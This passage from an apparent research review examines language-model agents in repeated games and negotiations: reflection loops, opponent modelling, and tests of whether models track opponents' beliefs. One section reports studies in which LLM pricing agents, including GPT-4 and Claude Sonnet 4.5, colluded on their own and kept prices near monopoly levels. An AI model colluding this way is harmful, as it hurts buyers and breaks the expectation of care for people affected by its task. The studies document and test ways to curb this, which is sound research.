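Negotiation gives agents more to learn from, because a deal can look good when they sign it and turn out badly later. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's imports. A game lasts 20 quarters, and the countries negotiate once a year. After they sign a deal, the simulation checks whether its terms are valid and how much the exporter can deliver. It then updates each country's score on an index that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and the supply of critical goods.

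The agent TACTIC runs on GPT-4o Mini with fixed weights. After the results of a deal arrive, the model compares its plan with the signed terms, the goods delivered and the economic outcome. It then classifies the problem as either a verbal agreement that never became a valid contract or a valid contract that achieved little. It uses this diagnosis to write notes on the partner and a short lesson, such as to change the product, the partner or the size of the demand.

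Kong and colleagues added the parts of the system one after another. The index is multiplied by 100, and the last column shows the percentage of trade targets the agents met.

| Version | Index | Targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 51.6 | 32.1 |
| + memory of past deals | 55.3 | 38.7 |
| + profiles of opponents | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| + planning | 63.9 | 56.2 |
| + reflection | 68.8 | 71.3 |

Reflection added 4.9 points to the index, about as much as planning did. Its effect on the trade targets was larger, at 15.1 percentage points. Because reflection was always added last, these figures measure only its effect on an agent that already has the other three parts. Its effect alone is unknown, as is whether planning would have added as much if it had been added after reflection.

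A second experiment tested whether the agent learned from game to game. The full agent played 20 games in a row and kept its memories, opponent profiles and strategy notes. A static version had the same parts but carried nothing over between games. In the first three games they scored almost the same, 58.2 and 58.4. In the last three, the full agent averaged 73.2 and the static one 65.2.

The full agent's gain of 15 points overstates what it learned, because the static version gained nearly 7 points without remembering any earlier game. Something else must have improved the later games, perhaps easier starting conditions or luck over only three sequences of games. The 8-point difference at the end is a fairer estimate of what the agent gained by keeping its notes, but it combines the effects of memories, profiles and guidance, so it doesn't measure reflection alone.

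These numbers don't measure how often agents cooperate. A country can raise its index through deals that benefit both sides or at another country's expense, since a larger import share for one supplier leaves less for the others. Kong and colleagues designed the simulation and the agent together, and they warn that delayed results and hidden information favour agents with memory and reflection. Memory and reflection may help less in negotiations with immediate feedback.

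### Writing a lesson and reading it again

Agents with reflection differ from agents without it in both writing lessons and reading them later. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates writing from reading. Its tasks are not games and involve no other player. An agent tries to complete a household task in a text-based simulation called AlfWorld, or to answer a question from HotPotQA that requires facts from several documents. After a failure, the agent starts again from the beginning.

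GPT-4o Mini had up to six attempts at each of 134 household tasks and up to five at each of 100 questions. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. Before each new attempt, the scaffold showed the stored reflections with a fixed probability and otherwise withheld them without deleting them. The researchers also included agents that always saw their reflections and agents that never had any. All versions of the agent shared the same first attempt.

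In the household tasks, agents that always saw their reflections solved 76.1%, and agents without reflections solved 74.6%. Agents that saw their reflections with a probability of 75% did best, solving 81.3%. In the question task, the agents without reflections finished slightly ahead, 50% to 49%, although they had been slightly behind in the middle attempts.

These differences are small. The gap between always showing the reflections and showing them three times out of four is seven of 134 household tasks. The stronger evidence is that the agents solved different tasks. Agents that always saw the reflections solved 15 household tasks that agents without them failed, but failed 13 that agents without them solved. A reflection can correct a mistake, but one that misidentifies the mistake can keep the agent following the wrong approach when a fresh attempt would have succeeded.

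Reflection also had mixed results on newer models when compared with simply retrying. Bai and colleagues tested three small models on simple web-page tasks and in a simulated online shop, with six attempts each. Reflexion, which stores self-criticism after each failure, beat plain retrying in four of the six combinations of model and environment. In the shop, it raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%. The benefit of reflection again depended on the model. If a study gives extra attempts only to the reflecting agent, gains from retrying will be mistaken for gains from reflection.

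A wrong lesson is likely to do more damage in a repeated game. In Bai and colleagues' tasks it wastes attempts, but each attempt starts from the same state. In a repeated game, the partner has seen the defection and may retaliate, which produces new evidence for the lesson. Occasionally withholding a lesson could therefore be useful. In the invented example above, the agent might cooperate in a round without its lesson, and the tit-for-tat partner would cooperate in the next one. The agent would then have evidence against its note, provided it checked the record when the lesson was restored.

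### Plans in a contest between groups

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) added a reflection loop to a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Every five rounds, the model drafted a long-term plan, criticised the draft in a second call and then produced a revised plan. The model saw the latest plan before every move.

The planner and the critic could read the record of all the player's past matches, but the player saw only the current or most recent one. Experience with earlier opponents could therefore affect later matches mainly through the plan. A bad plan would also stay in force for at least five rounds.

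Six copies of one model played in each of three types of tournament. In the first, every copy played all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, the copies formed two teams of three, played only members of the other team and tried to get the highest group score. The third combined the two, so copies played both teammates and rivals, and the prompt named both goals. This combined design draws on research on people, which suggests that repeated contact together with rivalry between groups produces more cooperation than either does alone.

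The table gives cooperation rates in percent, with the rate for the first round of each match in brackets.

| Model | Individual | Between groups | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 (27) | 23 (26) | 32 (39) |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21 (29) | 13 (29) | 43 (43) |
| Cogito 14B | 50 (61) | 59 (71) | 55 (65) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, as the theory predicts. Cogito cooperated most between groups. It also answered questions about the rules and the state of the game less accurately than the others, so Tonini and Galke suspect that its choices reflect a general bias more than a strategy.

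Much of the increase arose because players cooperated more with teammates than with rivals, and the second type of tournament had no matches between teammates. This difference may also affect the first-round figures, even though the prompt hid the opponent's identity in that round. In the combined tournament, two of a player's five opponents were teammates, so an unknown opponent had roughly a 40% chance of being one, compared with zero in the tournament between groups. A player could therefore have a good reason to open with cooperation in the combined tournament but not in the other, with or without a plan.

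The experiment doesn't show what the reflection loop contributed, because every player had one. The written goals also changed between tournaments, and the goals could have affected play directly or through the plans. Running the same tournaments without the plans would separate the direct and indirect effects. The paper's payoffs are also inconsistent. Its table gives 0 points for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector, while the printed prompt gives 1 and 0.

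### Pricing agents with written plans

Cooperation between players can harm others. When two sellers set prices repeatedly, each can gain customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that the sellers' cooperation means higher prices for buyers. Economists compare the resulting prices with the equilibrium price of a single round and with the higher monopoly price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

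In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave this task to GPT-4 agents. In each period, an agent set a price and wrote down plans and insights, which the scaffold showed it in the next period. Prices rose above the competitive level although nobody had told the agents to collude. Earlier pricing algorithms could also learn to keep prices high, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them. A language model can instead start from plain-language instructions.

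Fish and colleagues used two versions of those instructions that differed in a few harmless-looking phrases, and one led to clearly higher prices than the other.

Models newer than GPT-4 differ widely in how they set prices. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) measures pricing on a scale where 0 is the single-round equilibrium and values around 1 are close to the monopoly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 0 in more than 98% of rounds, with a median above 1 under both prompts tested. GPT-5 had a median of 0.54 under the first prompt, and its prices at times approached the monopoly level before falling back. Most of the small open models scored below 0. Under the second prompt, Llama-3.1 8B sold below cost most of the time and had a median of −3.1. That prompt also reduced the highest values across the models.

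A direct instruction had a stronger effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to about 1.03 to 1.05, close to the cost of production and below the single-round equilibrium. The agents therefore earned less than they would have under ordinary competition. Pairing different agents also weakened collusion, which is a reason for caution about the many experiments in which a model plays only against copies of itself.

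Written plans could amplify the effect of small differences in prompt wording. A phrase in the prompt may affect the first plan, which the model reads when it writes the second, so the phrase can influence later prices both directly and through the agent's notes. The price levels alone can't separate these two effects, because each agent ran with both its prompt and its own notes. To separate them, researchers would have to run agents with the same prompt and price history but without their notes, or with notes written under the other prompt.

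## Modules that model the opponent

An opponent model makes predictions that the other player's next move can prove wrong, whereas a false lesson from a reflection loop can last for many rounds because nothing checks it. The simplest version is one extra question in the prompt, and the most elaborate is a second language model that plays the opponent in simulated negotiations. Opponent models usually raise an agent's payoff, especially in games where players win by outguessing each other. But part of the gain from the elaborate ones comes from also having the agent compare several moves before it chooses.

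### Asking for a prediction first

Akata and colleagues tested their predict-first prompt in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. Two players each choose football or ballet, which were given neutral labels in the test. If both choose football, the player who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither earns anything. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that alternated, starting with GPT-4's favourite.

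GPT-4 chose its favourite option in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner in only five. But when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same game as one between two strangers, it predicted correctly from round 3.

With the predict-first prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5, and the players matched in eight rounds. The published rates imply that GPT-4's score rose from 50 to 71 points and its partner's from 35 to 65.

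The prompt gave GPT-4 no new information about its partner, but it let GPT-4 reason through the possible moves and their outcomes before deciding, instead of immediately answering with a single token. Prompting GPT-4 to reason at equal length about something other than the partner would show how much of the improvement came from the prediction.

The prompt also helped in the games against 195 people. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played against the predict-first version coordinated more often and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly change.

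### Scoring guesses about the opponent

A single prediction leaves no record of which ideas about the opponent have worked. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a module that keeps one. Their GPT-4 agent walks around a small map, collects items that stand for different moves, and then challenges another player. The module works as follows:

1. The model reads the record of past encounters and writes a hypothesis about the opponent, for example that it always plays rock.
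2. It uses each of the best hypotheses so far to predict the opponent's next move.
3. After the encounter, the scaffold raises the scores of hypotheses that predicted correctly and lowers the others.
4. The model sees the best hypotheses when it writes a new one, so it can revise them.
5. Once a hypothesis scores 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it and stops writing new ones until the score falls below 0.7 again.

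The scaffold updates each score V by the rule

V ← V + 0.3(r − V),

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A hypothesis that starts at 0 and predicts correctly four times reaches 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which passes the threshold. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23. Even a hypothesis with a perfect score of 1 drops to 0.4 after one miss. The agent can therefore abandon a belief quickly when an opponent changes strategy, but it will also keep losing confidence in a good description of a player who sometimes makes mistakes.

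Cross and colleagues compared this agent with PlanReAct, the same agent without the module. The table shows average rewards over five episodes against some of the scripted opponents.

| Game | Opponent | Without module | With module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Always plays rock | 15.6 | 50.5 |
| | Plays whatever beats the agent's last move | 21.1 | 23.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always cooperates | 78.8 | 78.7 |
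| | Always defects | 22.5 | 21.9 |
| | Tit-for-tat | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| | Cooperates, then defects | 24.9 | 20.9 |

In two-player rock, paper, scissors, the module raised the agent's average reward across all nine opponents from 12.8 to 44.9. One player's gain in that game is the other's loss, so the agent was exploiting its opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average across ten opponents rose only from 37.8 to 40.8. The agent did better against tit-for-tat because it cooperated more steadily and sometimes forgave a defection. Its reward against the unconditional cooperator did not increase, although defecting against such a player gives a higher reward in every encounter.

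Cross and colleagues then removed parts of the module and tested it in rock, paper, scissors. Using a separate model call for each reasoning step worked better than using one call for all of them. Scoring the hypotheses improved the results further, and revising them helped particularly against the opponent that countered the agent's last move. Keeping at least one earlier hypothesis made the biggest difference, but keeping more than three added little. With the same module, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 70B.

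### A diagram of the opponent's reasoning

In *SOM* (structured opponent modeling), Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o build a diagram of how its opponents decide. In one of their games, five players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. If they choose 30, 25, 25, 30 and 30, the average is 28 and the target is 22.4, so the two players who chose 25 win.

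The diagram starts with arrows from everything the opponent can directly observe to the opponent's choice. After each round, the model writes an explanation of what the opponent did. Another model call extracts an intermediate step from this explanation, such as the opponent's own estimate of the next average. The scaffold counts how often each step comes up and keeps the two most frequent. To predict the opponent's choice, the model works through the diagram one step at a time, using saved examples of its earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions.

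Cao and colleagues added these parts one after another. The win rates match those they report elsewhere against four opponents that reason step by step.

| Version | Average prediction error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| + direct arrows | 30.4% | 19% |
| + intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| + removal of rare steps | 26.9% | 54% |
| + saved examples | 25.3% | 61% |

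The direct arrows improved accuracy the most, but the intermediate steps raised the win rate the most, by 32 percentage points, while lowering the error by only 3.3. Perhaps small improvements in accuracy matter a lot when players choose similar numbers. Thinking about how others reason may also help the agent choose its own number, even if its predictions hardly change. The last two additions had smaller effects, which are hard to tell from chance because the final win rate has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

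The 4% starting point also makes the system look better than it is, because that agent did not reason in writing. An agent that reasoned step by step won 16% of rounds against the same opponents. One that used *k-level reasoning*, in which a player works out what others expect their rivals to do, won 54%. The full system beat k-level reasoning by only 7 percentage points, and while building its diagram it used about 97,000 tokens per game, compared with 25,000.

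In another test, Cao and colleagues gave the finished diagram and examples to smaller models without changing their weights. Llama 3 8B won 31% of rounds with them, compared with 7% when it only reasoned step by step. The examples contain GPT-4o's successful reasoning, so the smaller model may have learned from them both how to play the game and what this opponent tends to do. Testing it with a diagram and examples saved from games against a different kind of opponent would help separate these two effects.

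### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, is a much simpler way to model an opponent. Before round t, the player estimates the probability of each opponent move from its past frequency, so a move made k times in the previous t − 1 rounds gets probability k/(t − 1). The player then chooses the move with the highest expected payoff.

*Smooth* fictitious play adds some randomness, so that the opponent can't predict the player exactly. In round t, the player chooses the move a with the highest value of

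expected payoff of a + η_t × ε(a),

where ε(a) is random noise and η_t sets its size. If η_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the method has a useful guarantee about *regret*. Regret is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout, against the moves the opponent actually made. Expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, whatever the opponent does, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

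However, a player can have low regret and still play poorly. Against the alternating partner in the Battle of the Sexes, the estimated chance of football never falls below one half. At one half, football has an expected payoff of 5 and ballet 3.5, so a player using fictitious play without noise would choose football every time. That player would earn 50 points in ten rounds, as GPT-4 did without the predict-first prompt. The regret is zero because choosing the same option every round could not have earned more, but taking turns would have earned 85.

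Regret also does not account for how the opponent would have reacted to different play. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, noiseless fictitious play defects in every round, even against a player who would have cooperated forever.

### A repeated negotiation

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts smooth fictitious play to negotiation between language models. In the main game, a seller has an item that cost 43 to produce and a buyer has a budget of 63. Each knows only their own figure. They exchange offers and messages for up to ten turns, then start a new negotiation over the same kind of item.

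If they agree on a price p, the seller earns p − 43 and the buyer earns 63 − p. At a price of 50, for example, the seller earns 7 and the buyer 13. The two amounts add up to 20 at any price, and both players earn nothing if they fail to agree.

The researchers first tested whether agents improve just by seeing their past negotiations. Two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with access to that history. The researchers tried seven prompts for each side, including ones that told the agent to be cunning, desperate or fair. In most of the 49 combinations, agents earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

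Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to adapt. But the two players were dividing a fixed amount, so both could have learned without their average earnings changing. If the buyer and seller improve equally, the price may stay the same. Pairing each agent with an opponent that never changes its strategy would test adaptation more clearly.

### Simulating each offer to the end

Counting past moves doesn't work well in a negotiation, because players rarely send exactly the same message twice. Nor can an agent compare every possible message. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with a language model that imitates the opponent, and the full comparison with a small set of drafts. At each of its turns, the agent goes through four steps:

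1. **Draft.** The model thinks of five negotiating strategies and writes a message and an offer for each.
2. **Imitate.** Another call to a language model receives the rules and the record of past negotiations. It summarises how the opponent behaves and then answers as the opponent would.
3. **Simulate.** For each draft, the agent's model and the imitated opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
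4. **Choose.** The scaffold sends the draft that led to the highest simulated payoff.

Suppose three of the buyer's five draft offers are 44, 50 and 55. In the simulations, the seller walks away from 44, bargains 50 up to 52, and accepts 55 immediately. The buyer would earn 0, 11 and 8 points, so the scaffold sends the offer of 50. If the real seller rejects it, the scaffold adds the rejection to the record, which can change the next simulation.

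The imitating model is also instructed to be optimistic by assuming the best outcome for the agent when it isn't sure how the opponent would respond. This encourages the agent to try offers it has little evidence about, and the real opponent's reply can correct an assumption that is wrong.

The simulation is limited in two ways. It uses the ordinary model for the agent's own later moves, without five drafts at each turn, so an opening that needs skilful follow-up may look worse than it is. It also ends with the current negotiation, so it can include the seller's response to a low offer today, but not the seller remembering that offer and refusing to compromise tomorrow. The agent sees the earlier negotiations and can consider such later effects when it drafts its messages, but it chooses between the drafts only by their simulated payoff.

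### What a wrong prediction can cost

Liu, Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much inaccurate predictions can mislead the agent. They scale payoffs to run from 0 to 1. For each of the opponent's turns, they let ε be the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any set of replies. The simulated value of a strategy then differs from its real value by at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + …,

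summed over the opponent's remaining turns. Errors therefore add up over a negotiation, but they don't multiply.

The paper gives the same sum as the most an agent can lose by choosing the strategy that is best against the imitated opponent instead of the one that is best against the real opponent. The proof doesn't support this limit, because the agent can overrate one strategy and underrate another at the same time. Suppose two offers each pay 1 if the opponent accepts. The real chances of acceptance are 0.70 and 0.51, but the model predicts 0.60 and 0.61. Each prediction is off by 0.10, so the agent picks the second offer and loses 0.19 on average. The correct limit is twice the sum, which is 0.20 here.

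Even the corrected limit is too loose to be much use in practice. If the predictions are off by 0.05 at each of five turns, the possible loss is 0.5, or 10 of the 20 points in the buyer-seller game. The measure also counts different wording as an error, even when two messages mean the same thing. And the result assumes the agent finds the best strategy against the imitated opponent, whereas the real system compares only five drafts.

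### Gains for buyers and sellers

The opponents in the main comparison ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept a full record of earlier negotiations. The table shows how much Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 gained from each addition over the same model without it. *Thinking* switches on the model's built-in reasoning, which Llama lacks. *Judge* uses another model call to choose among the drafts without simulating them. *One reply* has the agent generate all the simulations in a single answer.

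| Model | Role | Thinking | Judge | One reply | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Buyer | +2.02 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +3.02 |
| | Seller | −1.47 | +2.06 | +1.36 | +2.80 |
| Qwen | Buyer | −0.42 | +4.06 | +2.58 | +10.04 |
| | Seller | +11.18 | +18.10 | +11.12 | +18.54 |
| Llama | Buyer | n/a | −1.82 | +0.30 | +4.80 |
| | Seller | n/a | +10.64 | +5.28 | +14.74 |

The paper's table doesn't state its units. If these are points, Qwen's gain of 18.54 as a seller is nearly all of the 20 available, so the seller would have had to earn almost nothing without help and almost everything with it. The paper's graphs show rewards divided by 20, so the table may give percentages of those 20 points. In that case, Qwen gains 3.7 points as a seller and 2.0 as a buyer. Percentages seem more plausible, but the comparisons between methods hold either way.

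The full method produced the largest gain in all six rows, although its lead over the judge was tiny for Qwen as a seller. The gain depended heavily on the model. Claude gained about 3 in either role, while Qwen gained more than three times as much as Claude when buying and more than six times as much when selling. This difference may partly reflect how well each model negotiated without help, since a model that already gets good prices has less to gain.

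Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that more thinking alone isn't enough for strategic play. Qwen's result as a buyer supports this, but Qwen gained 11.18 from thinking as a seller. In the other game they tested, in which players exchange resources, Claude also gained 27.45 from thinking when it made the first offer, close to the full method's 30.65.

The method also uses many more tokens. In a separate test with Gemini, four drafts per turn used about 11 times as many tokens as the unaided agent, and ten drafts used about 29 times as many. The gain was about the same, at 12.13 with four drafts and 12.73 with ten.

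### The opponent model or the extra drafts

The full method adds both an imitated opponent and several drafts to choose from, so its total gain doesn't measure the opponent model alone. The judge is a useful comparison because it chooses among drafts without simulating a reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested the opponent model with five drafts that the agent wrote independently, without first thinking of five different strategies, and drafts written this way tend to be more alike.

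The second game, an exchange game, shows whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Each player has 25 units of a resource worth 0.5 each to them and 5 units of another worth 2.5 each. The other player's holdings and values are reversed, so they can both gain by trading. The table averages the gains over three models and two positions in each game (buyer and seller in one, first and second mover in the other).

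| Version | Buyer-seller game | Exchange game |
|---|---|---|
| Varied drafts, chosen by a judge | +5.6 | +8.8 |
| Independent drafts, chosen by simulation | +2.0 | +11.7 |
| Varied drafts, chosen by simulation | +9.0 | +15.1 |

In the buyer-seller game, varied drafts and a judge achieved well over half of the full gain. Replacing the judge with simulations added 3.4, while replacing independent drafts with varied ones added 7.0. In the exchange game, simulation added more (6.3) than varied drafts did (3.4). These contributions can't be added together, because a good opponent model is of little use if all five drafts are nearly the same.

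The judge also sees the record of past negotiations and may predict the opponent's reactions before choosing. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of explicit simulation, and the benefit of knowing the opponent could be larger. But part of the advantage of simulation may come from working through the rules and possible outcomes, which would help against anyone. Running the same simulations without the record, or with another opponent's record, would show how much the agent gains from knowing this opponent. The imitated opponent did rank the drafts more accurately as the record grew, which suggests that the record helps.

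*Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work between a language model and a separately trained network. In a real-time strategy game, the language model identifies the opponent's strategy from a fixed set of features. The network then estimates how likely each possible counter-strategy is to win, and the scaffold picks the best one. The language model needs no retraining, but the network has learned from earlier matches, so an improvement can't be credited only to a better description of the opponent.

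### When the other player also gains

A higher payoff counts as exploitation only if it comes at the other player's expense. When a buyer and seller make a deal, a lower price helps the buyer exactly as much as it hurts the seller. But an agent can also earn more by reaching agreement more often. If the buyer and seller each earn 10 points per deal but complete only 80% of negotiations, each averages 8. If they complete all of them at the same price, each averages 10.

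The average gains don't separate these two effects. To tell whether the agent exploits its opponent, we would also need the share of negotiations that end in a deal and the opponent's earnings. Even a better price could come from firmer bargaining that might work against any opponent. The method helped buyers even when the seller's cost changed before every negotiation, so they weren't just remembering a price that had worked before.

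In number guessing, players compete for the same win, and the benefit of SOM disappeared when everyone used it. The agent with SOM won 61% of rounds against opponents that reasoned step by step, but only 19% against four copies of itself. Cao and colleagues estimate that equally matched players would each win about 20% to 30% of rounds, since several can tie.

The exchange game leaves more room for both players to gain. If each trades all 25 units of the resource it values less for the other's 25, each gains 50. A player who wanted to take as much as possible could instead give up only 5 units for 25. That player would gain 60 and the other nothing. An agent that considers only its own payoff has a reason to seek the second deal, even though the players' combined gain would be 60 instead of 100.

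Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the total value was highest when both players used their method. At least in this game, two agents that model each other can find better trades than two that don't. The researchers suggest that the method leads to more efficient equilibria, but a higher total doesn't show that the players reached an equilibrium, because either might still have gained by changing strategy alone.

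## Whether the agent has understood its opponent

An agent may earn more with an opponent model, as agents did when they simulated each offer in a negotiation, without understanding its opponent. It may guess the next move from how often each move was played before, or win by a habit that involves no guess. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested these possibilities separately and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made good use of correct information about an opponent's beliefs but was much worse at inferring those beliefs from past play.

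### What goes into a score

The test is a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, left and right. Both players choose at the same time. If they choose the same side, the seeker gains a point and the hider loses one. If they choose different sides, the hider gains the point. For a seeker, a good score can involve four things:

| Part | What the seeker does |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Estimates the chance that the hider will choose left |
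| Tracking beliefs | Estimates where the hider expects the seeker to look |
| Choosing the best response | Looks on the side where it predicts the hider will be |
| Earning points | Finds the hider |

Tracking the hider's beliefs helps a seeker predict its moves, but a seeker can often predict well without doing so. Suppose the hider always hides where the seeker has looked less often, and stays put when the counts are equal. After ten rounds, the seeker has looked left seven times and right three times, and the hider has hidden on the right nine times. The hider expects the seeker to look left, so it will hide on the right again. A seeker that only counts how often the hider has used each side will look right, because the hider has usually been there. It wins rounds 11 to 15 without modeling the hider's expectations.

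By then the seeker has looked right eight times and left seven times, so the hider moves to the left in round 16. The counting seeker has recorded the hider on the right 14 times and on the left once, so it keeps looking right and loses at least the next 13 rounds. A seeker that tracks what the hider has seen switches in round 16 and keeps winning. If the game had ended after round 15, the two seekers would have had the same score.

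The score is also a poor measure of how accurate a prediction is. If the hider goes right with a probability of 0.7, a seeker that estimates 0.51 and one that estimates 0.99 will both search the right side and average 0.4 points a round. Yet the estimate of 0.99 has a squared error of 0.084, about twice the 0.04 for a seeker that always answers 0.5.

### Predictions that don't guide play

A model can also predict correctly and then ignore its prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had open models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1 point and a loss −1, so a random player would average 1 point a round less than the best possible score. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves but fell 0.97 points a round short of the best score. If it had acted on its predictions, the shortfall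 would have been 0.05. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the knowing-doing gap.

Even when the prompt gave Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, the model still fell 0.24 points short. A simple learning program that began without knowing the payoffs fell only 0.08 points short.

A model can also play well while predicting poorly. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, fell only 0.07 points short against the same kind of opponent, although it predicted just 64% of the moves correctly. It can't have based its play on its stated predictions.

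Accuracy also depended on how the researchers asked for a prediction. Mixtral 8x7B was right 96.7% of the time when they read the prediction from its token probabilities, but only 33.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when it first reasoned in writing. A wrong stated prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model has failed to notice a pattern.

These models are now old, and the gap has probably narrowed. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models won more often than people did at repeated rock, paper, scissors "even without agentic scaffolds". But the opponents were programs that a player can beat by tracking patterns in their moves, so winning did not require understanding an opponent's beliefs.

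*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the predict-first prompt of Akata and colleagues in a different game. The model plays an employee who can work or shirk, and a program plays an employer who can inspect or not. The program learns from the employee's choices and accounts for how its own choices affect the employee. The table shows average payoffs per round over 150 rounds.

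| Model | Without a prediction | With a prediction | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

All three models earned much more when they had to predict first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than a coin toss. Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent. That may be true of GPT-4.1, but accurate predictions can't explain Gemini's gain.

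A more likely explanation for at least part of the improvement is that the question made the models less repetitive. Without it, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, and an employee who works so rarely is very easy to catch. The question raised those rates to 40% and 47%. Sohail and colleagues also found that groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more.

### Opponents with known beliefs

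The main opponents in Xie and colleagues' study are programs that reason about the other player to different depths. The programs come from *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), which used them in a hide-and-seek experiment with people. *Reading wild minds* describes a similar experiment with seven primate species.

The level 0 program tracks how often the other player chooses each side, much like fictitious play, and attributes no beliefs to that player. The level 1 program models its opponent as a level 0 player and estimates what that player predicts it will do. The level 2 program allows for a level 0 or a level 1 opponent and must infer which one it faces. Because these are programs, the researchers could read their beliefs and the exact probability of their next move, and compare them with a language model's answers.

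Three simpler opponents served as controls. One chose at random with a preference for one side, and another learned from its rewards. The third used *win-stay, lose-shift*, which means repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss.

In each main condition, a language model played 20 matches of 50 rounds. In one version it answered with only a move. In the other, it filled in a form:

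1. What strategy is the opponent using?
2. What will the opponent do next?
3. What is the best response?
4. What is the final move?

The table shows how the form changed the average score per match in two of the comparisons. A gain of 9 points means winning 4.5 more rounds out of 50.

| Model and opponent | Role | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 against level 2 | Hider | +9.0 | 3.9 to 14.1 |
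| | Seeker | +1.7 | −1.2 to 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B against win-stay, lose-shift | Hider | −31.9 | −34.0 to −29.6 |
| | Seeker | −26.8 | −30.4 to −22.9 |

The form clearly helped GPT-5.4 as a hider, but not as a seeker. GPT-5.4 played these games with its built-in reasoning switched off, so it could reason in writing only when filling in the form. Some of the gain may come from writing out its reasoning rather than from the form's specific questions.

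Qwen's large losses are surprising because win-stay, lose-shift is easy to beat. If the seeker has just found the hider, the hider will move, so the seeker should switch sides. If the seeker has just missed, the hider will stay on the other side, so the seeker should switch again. The same is true with the roles reversed. A player that alternates between left and right therefore wins every round after the first, even if it never looks at the opponent's moves.

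Something like this seems to have happened in one test. When Qwen2.5-72B answered with only a move, it scored exactly 48 points in all 20 matches in one role, the score for losing one round and winning 49. If Qwen2.5-32B had a similar habit of alternating, the form may have disrupted it.

The Qwen comparison is also less reliable than the one for GPT-5.4. Xie and colleagues ran new games for both versions of GPT-5.4, using the same random seeds for the opponents. For Qwen, they compared the form with older archived runs that also differed in prompts, software and token limits. In one archived hider form, the model had to give the opponent's next "hiding action", although the model itself was the hider. This wording may have hurt Qwen as a hider, but it can't explain the loss as a seeker.

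The form had no consistent effect across the other Qwen models either. It lowered the 7B model's score as a seeker against all six opponents, by 0.8 to 23.2 points. For the 14B model as a hider, the changes ranged from −4.8 to +21.7 points.

A separate analysis of Qwen2.5-7B's forms shows that the model sometimes failed to work out the best response to its own prediction. Its final move matched its stated best response in all 2,000 decisions, but that response was correct for its prediction in 95.9% of decisions as a hider and only 39.4% as a seeker. In both roles, the model tended to choose the side opposite to its prediction, which is right for a hider and wrong for a seeker. More accurate predictions would therefore have lowered its score as a seeker.

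### Using a belief and working it out

GPT-5.4 did not have this problem. In a small test with three answer formats, its choice fitted its prediction in all 54 decisions under each format, so its mistakes must have come from the predictions.

To find out why the predictions were poor, Xie and colleagues set GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning to medium, gave it recorded matches, and asked it to predict the opponent's next move and choose its own. One version of the prompt included GPT-5.4's own estimate of what the opponent believed, and another included the opponent's true belief from the simulator.

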